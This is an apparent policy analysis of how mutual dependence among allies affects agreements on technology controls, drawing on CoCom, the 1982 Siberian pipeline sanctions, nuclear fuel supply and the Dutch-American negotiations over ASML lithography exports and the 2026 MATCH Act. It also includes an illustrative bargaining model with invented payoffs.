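Fear of being cut off works against almost all of these mechanisms. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that successful coercion needs a credible threat to punish defiance and an equally credible assurance that those who comply will not be punished. An ally that adopts a common standard wants to know that it will keep its access. If a partner withdraws access over an unrelated dispute, the ally has less reason to comply and more reason to look for substitutes. Farrell and Newman describe this reaction in China, where the government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers after Washington moved to exclude the Chinese company ZTE from global supply chains. Each substitute an ally builds also reduces what it would lose from a break, which makes its promises less believable.

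Governments may also use their bargaining power for goals other than safety. A supplier country can press the United States on tariffs, on exemptions for its companies' sales to China or on safety, but it probably can't win on all three. An organised industry lobbies over tariffs, and ministers can put a figure on their cost. The benefits of a safety rule are uncertain and go to every country, including those that gave up nothing for it. A government is therefore likely to put safety last unless it cares about it unusually strongly.

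Dependent parties may also withhold criticism, even if nobody threatens them. An institute that tests models with the developer's consent has to consider how its report on one model could affect its access to the next, and its government may worry about losing access to chips or shared intelligence. With fewer objections, an agreement could be easier to sign, but it would probably be weaker.

Common controls also cost some countries much more than others. A stricter rule on sales of chipmaking machines to China would be expensive for the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and would cost Britain almost nothing. Keohane and Nye point out that a larger joint gain doesn't stop the parties from fighting over their shares. In their view, a common danger removes conflicts of interest only if it threatens a system on which everyone depends, all countries are significantly vulnerable, and only one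 solution exists. Some people believe that advanced AI meets the first two conditions. It doesn't meet the third, because governments could reduce the danger by testing models, restricting chips or regulating developers, and each choice would place the costs on different countries.

Finally, a dominant government may not need an agreement. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control many foreign companies' exports whether or not their governments consent. This can produce a common rule quickly, but it gives Washington little reason to compromise, and a later administration can change the rule on its own. But Farrell and Newman argue that the United States would lose much of its power if it drove allies away, because they control some hubs and could build alternatives to others.

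### Three conditions for leverage

Leverage here is the ability to change another government's decision because that government would suffer from losing something you control. A middle power is a country with economic or technical weight that doesn't lead AI development as the United States and China do. Dylan uses interviews about the Dutch-American talks on export controls to derive three conditions a middle power must meet to have leverage over a leading power.

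The middle power must control something that the leading power can't easily replace. The loss must harm the leading power more than it harms the middle power. And the middle power must be able to withstand escalation, at least for the period that matters. Escalation can be vertical, within the same supply chain, or horizontal, into areas such as finance and military protection.

These conditions apply to coercion. A middle power can succeed without meeting any of them if it offers useful expertise or persuades the other side that a rule benefits both.

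### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A supplier country makes a machine that a buyer country needs, and it threatens to withhold the machine unless the buyer accepts a safety rule. If the buyer accepts, the supplier gains 15 and the buyer loses 7. If the supplier withholds the machine, the supplier loses 20 and the buyer loses 60. The buyer can respond by cutting off parts and software, in which case the supplier loses another 80 and the buyer another 10.

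| Outcome | Supplier | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The buyer accepts the rule at once | +15 | −7 |
| The supplier withholds the machine, and the buyer does nothing | −20 | −60 |
| The supplier withholds the machine, and the buyer replies | −100 | −70 |

The threat looks strong at the first step. The buyer would lose three times as much as the supplier and could avoid the whole loss by giving up 7. The supplier meets the first two conditions.

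It fails the third. Once the buyer replies, the supplier has lost 100 trying to get something worth 15. The buyer has good reason to reply. Replying costs it another 10, but if a quick end to the embargo would save it the full 60, the reply is worthwhile if it has more than a 10/60, or about 17%, chance of success. A supplier facing a further loss of 80 would probably resume deliveries. Both governments can work this out in advance, so the buyer refuses and the supplier backs down.

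Carrying out the threat would leave the supplier worse off even if the buyer did not respond, since the supplier would give up 20 to gain 15. The threat can benefit the supplier only if the buyer gives in before the supplier acts.

The buyer may not be sure that the supplier is bluffing, however. The supplier's parliament may be angry, or its ministers may wrongly expect no reply. Let $p$ be the probability, in the buyer's judgement, that the supplier will really withhold the machine. Refusing then costs the buyer $70p$ on average, and it should accept the rule if

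$$70p > 7, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 10\%.$$

If the rule cost the buyer 35, $p$ would have to be above 50%. An uncertain threat therefore works much better for getting small concessions than large ones.

The supplier takes a risk as well. Crescenzi (2003), in *Economic Exit, Interdependence, and Conflict*, models a similar dispute, in which a government that makes a threat and then backs down loses standing at home and abroad. Suppose this costs the supplier 5. If $a$ is the chance that the buyer gives in, bluffing pays when

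$$15a > 5(1-a), \quad \text{that is, when } a > 25\%.$$

A supplier that had bound itself to carry out the threat would gain from making it only if $15a > 100(1-a)$, which means the chance $a$ that the buyer gives in must be above about 87%. Bluffing is attractive at much lower odds, and a buyer that knows this will take the supplier's threats less seriously.

The result depends heavily on how much the supplier values the rule. If its government believed that the rule would prevent a disaster, it might value the rule at 150, and accepting a loss of 100 would make sense if doing so secured the rule. That would be an extreme case of Keohane and Nye's point about the weaker side caring more. For ordinary disputes, the example supports Sim and colleagues' advice that a country keep its chokepoint as a deterrent within allied coalitions and not use it routinely.

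### What would count as evidence

A threat that works leaves little trace, because nobody has to carry it out. So the absence of embargoes and the presence of quarrels among the six are both weak evidence either way. Crescenzi finds that when breaking off economic ties would be very costly, low-level disputes become more common and serious conflict rarer. Better evidence comes from what officials feared at the time, what they asked for, and what they gave up to get it. Silence is the hardest mechanism to observe, since an institute that softens a report will seldom say so.

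| Mechanism | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Few parties needed | A handful of governments agree on a rule that covers nearly all supply | Talks stall even among two or three governments, or outsiders fill the gap |
| Exchange of hostages | A government keeps a costly promise because of what a partner could withhold | Governments break promises and their partners go on supplying them |
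| Access for commitments | Negotiators tie chips or models to testing or security rules | Access deals cover only investment, tariffs and China |
| Information from hubs | Company records expose a breach, and governments share them | Governments can't obtain the records, or keep them to themselves |
| Fear of being cut off | After losing access, allies buy substitutes and leave joint schemes | After losing access, allies strengthen joint schemes |
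| Bargaining power spent elsewhere | Governments drop safety requests to win on trade or China policy | A government gives up a trade gain for a safety commitment |
| Silence of weak parties | Officials shelve a rule or soften a finding to protect access | An institute publishes damaging results and keeps its access |
| Unequal losses | The countries with most to lose hold out longest or demand compensation | Those countries sign as readily as the rest |
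| Dominant party acts alone | Washington imposes a rule during talks, or allies copy its text unchanged | Washington changes its own rule to win an ally's consent |

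## What happened when allies depended on one another in earlier technology controls?

During the Cold War, Western governments tried to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc and to stop more countries from using civilian nuclear power to develop nuclear weapons. They relied on one another for money, machine parts and reactor fuel, so their disputes are good evidence of whether dependence helps allies agree on controls, although only the nuclear controls amounted to a safety standard.

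### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work on 1 January 1950. Its first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. West Germany joined within months and Japan in 1953. CoCom met in Paris, largely in secret, and kept lists of arms, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the founders probably never wrote their agreement down. CoCom wasn't based on a treaty and couldn't punish its members.

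American money launched the allied controls on exports to communist states. In 1949, the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. An American law, the Battle Act, threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to communist states. No country lost aid under it, partly because Washington could avoid a quarrel by approving an ally's sale as an exception. By 1955, Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the American aid it received.

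The threat of losing aid therefore can't explain why CoCom survived until March 1994, and it doesn't fully explain the early years either. Members cut the embargo list from 265 items to 170 between March and August 1954, although American aid that year still exceeded Western Europe's trade with the East. The fighting in Korea had stopped the year before, and the allies were less worried. *Economic Containment*, Mastanduno's history of the committee up to 1990, treats CoCom as a case of effective cooperation. That seems fair for arms, which no member wanted to sell to the Soviet Union, but members argued much more about civilian goods.

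CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block a sale. A company that wanted to sell a listed item applied to its own government, which put the request to the other members at a weekly meeting. CoCom considered 1,087 such requests in 1977 and refused only 31. The United States had objected to 30 of those 31. Of the 1,087 requests, 419 were American, and none of these was refused.

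The unanimity rule protected small members from controls they hadn't accepted, but it also made old controls hard to remove. A panel of the US National Academies argued in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* that a single objection could keep an outdated item on the list. Other governments would then accept the control in name but enforce it laxly.

Governments had commercial reasons to seek exceptions or overlook violations. West German, French and Japanese officials told the US Office of Technology Assessment that if their companies didn't sell a civilian technology to the Soviet Union, somebody else would. They also suspected that American objections protected American sales. In July 1978, President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, but he changed his mind in April 1979. In the meantime, companies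 in other countries had also held back, but a French company eventually won the contract.

Members could openly override CoCom by declaring a national interest, but they did so only about 12 times in 30 years. More often they kept awkward cases off the agenda, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China. OTA heard many accusations of outright cheating, but most of the evidence was circumstantial.

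The best-documented violation of CoCom rules came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, supplied computer equipment to control them. The machines could cut smoother submarine propellers, which made the submarines quieter. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*, Japan's trade ministry, MITI, believed the machines were a model that CoCom rules allowed.

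American intelligence learned of the sale only in 1986. According to Studies in Intelligence's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, Japan denied the violation three times before admitting it in mid-1987. By then the American press had the story, and Congress was considering a two-to-five-year ban on Toshiba's products. Japan revised its export-control procedures under that threat. Congress passed sanctions anyway in August 1988, although the administration argued for working with allies to improve CoCom instead. Congress punished Toshiba even though Japan had changed its rules, which illustrates the problem with assurances that Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro describe.

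The Toshiba affair led to some tightening. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) credits it with drawing attention to how seriously each member took CoCom. In January 1988, CoCom set up a working group on common standards of licensing and enforcement, and in June 1990 members agreed to comply fully by April 1991. The affair was probably not the only cause, since CoCom had already been trying to revive itself. In Japan, the practical change was limited. A legal amendment provided for MITI to consult the Foreign Ministry on security cases, but a senior Foreign Ministry official told the *Christian Science Monitor* that whether MITI did so was "entirely up to them".

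### The Siberian pipeline

Because CoCom decisions had to be unanimous, Washington sometimes looked for another way to control its allies' exports. In November 1962, it asked them through NATO to stop selling large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany, over which Washington had the most political leverage, made its companies cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the request, and Italy and Japan went on selling. The Soviet Union bought pipe elsewhere, expanded its own production and finished the pipeline about a year late. The United States could get its most dependent ally to comply, but an embargo also needed the cooperation of the others.

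Twenty years later, the dispute was over Siberian gas. West Germany, France and Italy wanted to buy the gas, and their companies wanted to supply equipment for the pipeline. The Congressional Research Service (1982) cited an estimate that Soviet orders for this and other gas pipelines might reach $10–15 billion in the first half of the 1980s. European turbine makers relied on the American company General Electric for rotors.

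After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American exports of pipeline equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982, he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. It applied even to contracts they had already signed.

European governments rejected the American claim to control these companies. The European Community (1982) called the measure unlawful and argued that "goods and technology do not have any nationality". On 2 August, Britain's trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, used a 1980 law to forbid four companies in Britain from obeying the embargo. In a Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1982), an opposition peer said about 3,000 jobs were at stake, and another pointed out that unemployment was already close to 20% in Clydebank, where the turbine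 maker John Brown operated. Cockfield complained that the United States was still selling the Soviet Union large quantities of grain.

The American-owned company Dresser France held back a shipment for three days while diplomats negotiated. According to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past, the French government then ordered the ship to sail. The US government penalised the company, and by the end of the dispute it had denied American oil and gas goods and technical data to six companies in Britain, France, West Germany and Italy.

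The Europeans couldn't quickly replace the American company General Electric as a supplier for the Soviet pipeline. On 9 November 1982, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told the National Security Council (1982) that most observers thought the French company Alsthom-Atlantique would need at least two years to take General Electric's place. Weinberger wanted to keep some sanctions until the allies made firm commitments. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige feared that continued sanctions would lead the French company to move into General Electric's world market, and he expected the sanctions to weaken within a couple of years as companies found ways round them. Secretary of State George Shultz expected the Soviet Union to finish the pipeline anyway and did not want American sanctions to look like a failure when it did.

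Four days later, Reagan lifted the sanctions in a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982), less than five months after extending them to foreign companies. He announced that the allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, would strengthen controls on strategic goods and would monitor their financial dealings with the Soviet Union. Weinberger had called the deal mostly "an agreement to consider an agreement". According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), the promise on gas was probably moot because European demand had fallen, and France later denied being a party to the agreement.

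The sanctions may have made allies more willing to tighten CoCom's controls, as Reagan's officials believed. OTA reports that many informed observers instead thought the United States made progress when it presented carefully documented evidence that the Soviet military was using a particular Western technology. By 1985, CoCom had added semiconductor manufacturing equipment to its controls and settled a ten-year argument about computers. The compromise on computers also removed less powerful models from the list, so the allies benefited too.

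The controls also cost American companies sales. Multinational Monitor (1987) reports that Caterpillar, the American maker of heavy machinery, lost market share while it waited for licences to sell to the Soviet Union, and that most of that share went to Japan's Komatsu. OTA was more worried about trade among Western countries, which was worth far more than trade with the Soviet Union. A European company that had seen Washington interrupt existing contracts had a reason to avoid American parts in future.

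### Nuclear fuel

Most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium, which has been processed to raise its share of the isotope that splits most easily. A country that can enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and a country that reprocesses used fuel can extract plutonium, which also works in bombs. In the first decades of civilian nuclear power, the United States was its allies' main source of enriched uranium. In return for the uranium, the allies promised to use it peacefully and accepted safeguards, which are accounting checks and inspections meant to detect diversion to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took over much of the inspecting.

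Dependence on American enriched uranium may have led West Germany to abandon a plan to build a $600 million nuclear power station at Kaliningrad, in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain objected to the plan in CoCom in January 1975 because the Soviet Union had never accepted inspections. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* reports that West Germany feared losing its uranium imports from the United States if the project went ahead. In March 1976, West Germany announced that the project was over, officially because of a disagreement about supplying electricity to West Berlin. Many people suspected that the American objection was the real reason, but OTA couldn't establish this.

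In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States, France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to try to agree on common export rules. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its first guidelines, published in 1978, asked buyers to accept safeguards on what they bought. The group did not make safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities a general condition of supply until 1992.

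The United States adopted that stricter condition in March 1978. Under its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, a country without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that used nothing American, before it could sign a nuclear cooperation agreement (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The act also required that the United States have the right to approve any reprocessing of American fuel.

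Washington offered a reliable supply of fuel in exchange. In a letter held by the Ford Library (1976), the Ford administration had described a bill to assure supply as the most important step it could take against the spread of nuclear weapons. The text of the act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-242* (1978), lists reliable deliveries to countries with effective non-proliferation policies among its purposes. This is the clearest case of a supplier trading access for safety commitments, one of the mechanisms in the previous section.

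The results were mixed. Under its agreements with Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, the United States had no right of consent to reprocessing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 let cooperation continue until March 1980 if Euratom agreed to negotiate, as Carter (1980) explained in *Exports of Nuclear Fuels Letter to the Speaker of the House*. Euratom agreed to discussions in July 1978, and American presidents then kept renewing the exemption. The old agreement was due to expire at the end of 1995, and its replacement, Euratom's *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996), came into effect 18 years after the act.

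The United States also made concessions on reprocessing. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, criticises it for giving certain partners long-term consent in advance, and describes 1978 to 1996 as a period of "systematic dismantling".

GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) found that the promised fuel assurances either had not materialised or offered little incentive. GAO expected a worldwide surplus of enrichment capacity by the mid-1980s. Officials, industry representatives and foreign buyers told GAO that American policy had contributed to some decisions to buy from other countries, but GAO couldn't separate the policy's effect from that of price and other causes.

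The European alternatives were older than the act. In 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty that led to their joint enrichment company, Urenco. France and its partners founded Eurodif in 1973. Both dates precede the Indian test and Washington's decision in 1974 to stop taking new enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked. The 1978 terms therefore can't have caused either venture, though they gave customers another reason to buy from Urenco and Eurodif. Eurodif's large plant began production in 1979, so the United States was demanding more from buyers just as they gained another supplier.

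Dependence probably helped to spread inspections. By 1981, 112 countries without nuclear weapons had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 12 of them since the US passed its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978, although GAO couldn't tell how much American law had influenced them. Thirty years after the act, Squassoni (2008) wrote that its objectives had no prospect of being achieved soon.

### How closely AI resembles these cases

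CoCom targeted an enemy outside the group. Allied limits on selling chipmaking machines to China also target an outside country, but a safety standard for frontier models would have to bind companies inside the allied countries as well. Nuclear supply conditions did bind allies, so they are the closer comparison for such a standard.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required countries that bought American nuclear fuel to accept inspections, but it set no such condition for American enrichment plants. With AI, many of the models that allies want to test are American, so the customers would be asking to inspect the supplier. The nuclear precedent fits better when an ally buys American chips and accepts conditions on its data centres, which is why some proposals for compute governance copy it.

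Misuse of AI could also be harder to observe. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a country's records, but *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)* points out that violations in Iraq and North Korea came to light only in the 1990s. Governments can count AI chips, but they can't tell from the count how dangerous a model is. Somebody can also copy a model's weights without anything going missing. In the Toshiba affair, American intelligence took years to discover even the sale of machines two storeys high.

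Private companies own most of the AI technology that the six would want to control. The American government owned the enrichment plants, so it could directly promise or refuse fuel. It has no such stock of frontier models, so it would need a law or the developers' consent to offer allies access in return for safety commitments. Governments can also give a private company contradictory orders, as they did to Dresser France. The foreign direct product rule creates a similar risk for companies that make chipmaking tools abroad. But state ownership doesn't guarantee compliance, since Kongsberg belonged to the Norwegian state.

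A supplier's advantage may also fade sooner in AI than it did in nuclear fuel. Eurodif began production about six years after it was founded, and in the meantime many buyers had few other suppliers. AI buyers can already use open models for routine work, though chips are much harder to replace.

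## Has control of ASML given the Netherlands bargaining power?

If any middle power has leverage in the AI supply chain, the Netherlands should, because only ASML can make EUV machines. Two disputes with the United States test whether it does. Between 2022 and 2024, the two governments negotiated over sales of ASML's older DUV machines to China. Since April 2026, the Dutch government has opposed an American bill that would restrict those sales much further.

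### The talks on DUV machines

In 2019, the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling an EUV machine to China. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, writes that the government withdrew the export licence after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House. Chinese chipmakers then turned to DUV machines, which can print finer features than usual if a factory exposes the same wafer several times. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), Huawei gets its Ascend AI chips this way, at a higher cost and with more defective chips.

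In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of 11 types of American equipment for making advanced chips and encouraged its allies to adopt equivalent rules. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November that Washington couldn't simply impose such rules, "because the Americans need us too". Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls* reported that the Dutch were also consulting European and Asian allies.

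According to Dylan's reconstruction, President Biden raised the DUV machines with Rutte at the White House in January 2023. In public, Rutte spoke only of "gradual progress", which the think tank CEPA read as a diplomatic admission of disagreement. Later that month, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded an unpublished deal with the Dutch to limit exports of the machines.

The Dutch rules of June 2023 required a licence for DUV machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is the error in aligning a new pattern with the one beneath it, and it matters most when a factory exposes the same wafer several times. They covered ASML's three most advanced DUV models but left out two older ones, the 1970i and the 1980i.

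In October 2023, the United States restricted the older models itself. By removing the de minimis threshold, it brought machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres under US law if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips.

The Dutch government began requiring its own licences for the same two models in September 2024, which ended the American claim to control them. ASML expected no change to its business, according to Tom's Hardware's *China vexed at expansion of ASML chip tool export controls*, so the main change was which government issued the licence. China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied" and accused Washington of coercing other countries, the South China Morning Post reported.

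In December 2024, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment and to sales to certain blacklisted companies. Exporters in the Netherlands were exempt, so the new rules affected ASML mainly when someone re-exported its machines from a third country. The Dutch responded by requiring export licences for more equipment from April 2025, including measuring and inspection tools. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* explains that ASML would then apply for those licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one.

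On one point the Dutch did not follow. In April 2024, Washington sent a delegation that included Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, to press them to stop ASML from servicing machines it had already sold to China, as Fortune (2024) reported. Two years later, the Netherlands and Japan still allowed their companies to do this work, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

### What the negotiators said afterwards

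Dylan interviewed former senior Dutch and American officials to find out whether control of ASML had changed American decisions. ASML is a "most likely" case, meaning one where leverage should be easiest to find. If even such a strong chokepoint gives its government little leverage, weaker ones probably give less.

The interviews support the view that the Dutch would not have restricted exports of DUV machines when they did without American pressure. One former US official said "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". The Dutch had good commercial reasons not to restrict exports. China accounted for 70% of ASML's sales of DUV immersion machines in 2024, and ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers that year, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

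The Dutch arguably still had leverage. American officials presented their October 2022 controls partly as a concession to allies. The controls reduced sales for American toolmakers, particularly Lam Research, and addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. Estevez said at the time that allies wanted the United States to have "skin in the game", and described the controls as a "down payment".

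The Dutch also acted slowly. Their rules came about five months after the deal, and in September 2023 the government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping restricted machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Even the American extension of controls in October 2023 was somewhat useful to Dutch ministers, who could tell China that Washington had forced them.

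Dylan nevertheless concludes that ASML gave the Dutch little leverage on its own. Washington would not have adopted the October 2022 controls unless it had expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, and the two governments had agreed in advance when the Dutch rules would take effect. After American officials learned of the generous licences, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023, and the Dutch revoked licences for two models of ASML machine in January 2024. The volume of sales had also surprised the Dutch government. According to one US official, Wennink responded to American criticism by blaming his own government.

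The agreed timetable seems weaker evidence than the rest. A government can bargain for a delay before it makes a deal as well as after, and ASML earned a lot of money in the extra months it got.

The reasons American officials gave for their restraint are stronger evidence against Dutch leverage. They could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One called it a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to implement. They held back partly because they feared that allies would design American components out of their machines, but mainly because the Biden administration wanted allies to cooperate willingly. Sullivan has said of allies that "you work with them rather than coerce them". No former US official named Dutch retaliation as a reason for the delay, and several thought they should have moved faster.

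The former officials didn't mention retaliation even among their lesser reasons, so they had probably either not considered it or thought it too unlikely to plan for. They may, however, prefer to remember acting on principle rather than out of fear. The concern about American components is better evidence of Dutch bargaining power, because it means Washington did take account of something ASML could do in response, even if the harm would have built up over years.

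The study covers a single negotiation, and the officials interviewed were recalling decisions made at least two years earlier. Dylan published it as a preview of a forthcoming paper and doesn't state the number of interviews, so readers can't judge how representative the answers are. The study mostly describes an administration that had come to office promising to repair alliances. A different administration might have feared Dutch retaliation just as little and used the rule immediately.

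### Why the machines gave so little leverage

The Netherlands seems to meet the first of Dylan's three conditions for leverage, since nobody else can supply EUV machines. But the United States wanted Dutch consent to keep DUV machines out of China, and it could largely replace that consent with its own law. Casteels argues that the United States has more substitutes for Dutch consent than the Netherlands has for American markets and components. Relying on American law, though, would have meant policing a foreign company's sales without much help from its government, which is probably one reason American officials preferred an agreement.

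It is less clear who would have lost more from a break. Without new EUV machines, American chip designers and cloud companies might eventually have lost more than ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, but the much smaller Dutch economy would have suffered first.

ASML relies so heavily on American technology that the Netherlands could not have withstood escalation. One of Dylan's interviewees said that using ASML as a weapon would take a tolerance for risk that the Dutch "have not been prepared to show".

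Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel argue that American dependence on Dutch cooperation gives Europe leverage. Casteels replies that export control is a national power under EU law, so the United States can deal with one member state at a time. The Netherlands negotiated as a country of 18 million people rather than as part of the EU, even though much of what makes ASML irreplaceable comes from Germany.

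The Dutch still kept their own licensing system, had months to prepare, and saw American companies accept restrictions first. ASML could also go on servicing its machines in China. The Dutch gained these things because Washington valued their cooperation, and the gains lasted only as long as Washington preferred persuasion rather than coercion.

### The MATCH Act

By 2026, many members of Congress had lost patience with persuasion. On 2 April, Republicans and Democrats introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both houses. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, sponsored the House version, and AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors.

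*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office, summarises the original bill, which would prohibit sales of the most important chipmaking tools, including all DUV immersion machines, to any buyer in China, whereas existing rules mostly depend on who the buyer is or what kind of chip it makes. The bill would also tighten limits on equipment, servicing and technical support for five named Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and SMIC. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls.

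The deadline may be longer than the 150 days that news reports still gave in November. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Baumgartner offered for the committee stage, gives allies 240 days and lets the Commerce Secretary extend this once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking verifiable steps to comply.

If an ally missed the deadline, the substitute would require the Commerce Secretary to apply American controls to that ally's companies. The controls could cover any machine with any American content, or with a chip presumably made using American technology, which includes practically everything ASML sells. The Secretary could also act indirectly, by restricting essential components or removing the exemptions that allied exporters now have.

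An ally that later adopted the same controls could get its exemption back. But if it then weakened them, even only in how it handled licence applications, the United States would have to reimpose its own controls within 60 days of finding out. Licences like those the Dutch issued to ASML in September 2023 would trigger this clause. The act would expire after five years.

The substitute version of the bill requires a licence for servicing ASML's machines in China, though journalists usually describe the bill as banning ASML from this work outright. But officials are expected to review servicing applications under "the same standard", which may mean the presumption of denial that applies to sales. Servicing includes repairs, remote work, software updates and training.

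The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April, along with many other export-control measures. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) called the session the largest significant one on export controls in the history of Congress. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) predicted objections from the White House and industry. The administration was trying to keep relations with China calm and had not substantially updated the chip-equipment controls since the December 2024 rules.

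### The case for the bill

The bill's sponsors argue that the present arrangement is unfair to American companies and doesn't work. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron are. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who endorsed the bill, said that foreign suppliers had been able to "free ride" while the United States bore the cost of the controls.

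China has taken advantage of the difference. According to IO+, Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are now thought to be running in China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that China would use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. In an April report on how China acquires chipmaking technology, his committee recommended passing the act (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*).

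Restrictions on servicing would probably have the largest effect. ASML and Tokyo Electron station staff permanently at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts, and some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this servicing. ChinaTalk is more cautious, because many of these engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly, and Chinese companies already make some of the parts. But China could not easily replace an ASML lithography machine that was broken beyond repair.

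The MATCH Act's sponsors can also point out that Washington has tried negotiating. The bill follows more than three years of talks and leaves time for more, whereas the Reagan administration surprised its allies in 1982 by extending the pipeline sanctions to their companies. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET called it prudent to work with allies first and impose extraterritorial controls only afterwards.

### The Dutch case against it

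The Dutch government's main objection is to the way the bill reaches beyond American borders. It accepts that some sales to China are dangerous and prefers to judge them case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15%. On 2025 figures that is

$$0.14 \times 32.7 \approx 4.6 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.15 \times 32.7 \approx 4.9 \text{ billion euros}.$$

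This is several times the $1–1.5 billion in Chinese service revenue that commentators usually cite, so Dassen was presumably including lost sales of machines.

Opponents also doubt that the bill would work. China's main memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, and losing access to foreign suppliers would push China to develop its own tools faster. China could retaliate by restricting raw materials. It has also threatened heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML might have to break either American or Chinese rules. Critics find these risks hard to accept while Nvidia sells advanced AI chips to China and gives the US government a quarter of the proceeds.

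CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* adds the legal objection that the Dutch and Japanese governments can't impose controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-member group that coordinates export controls on goods with military uses. It argues that changing this would take slow and difficult legislation. The Dutch rules of 2023 and 2024 suggest that the obstacle is less absolute. Still, a government that needs parliament to change the law would struggle to do so in 150 days, particularly if voters thought it was acting under a foreign threat.

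### The campaign in Washington and The Hague

The Dutch objected quietly at first. In May 2026, Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in writing that the government had raised its concerns with Congress and the administration, the South China Morning Post reported. In June he met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress in Washington, according to The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. It was the second visit by Dutch ministers in a short time, and NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described Sjoerdsma as mainly irritated.

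That month, the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and reduce reliance on Chinese technology. Darroch (2026) writes in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* that the government hoped to show Congress it was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions.

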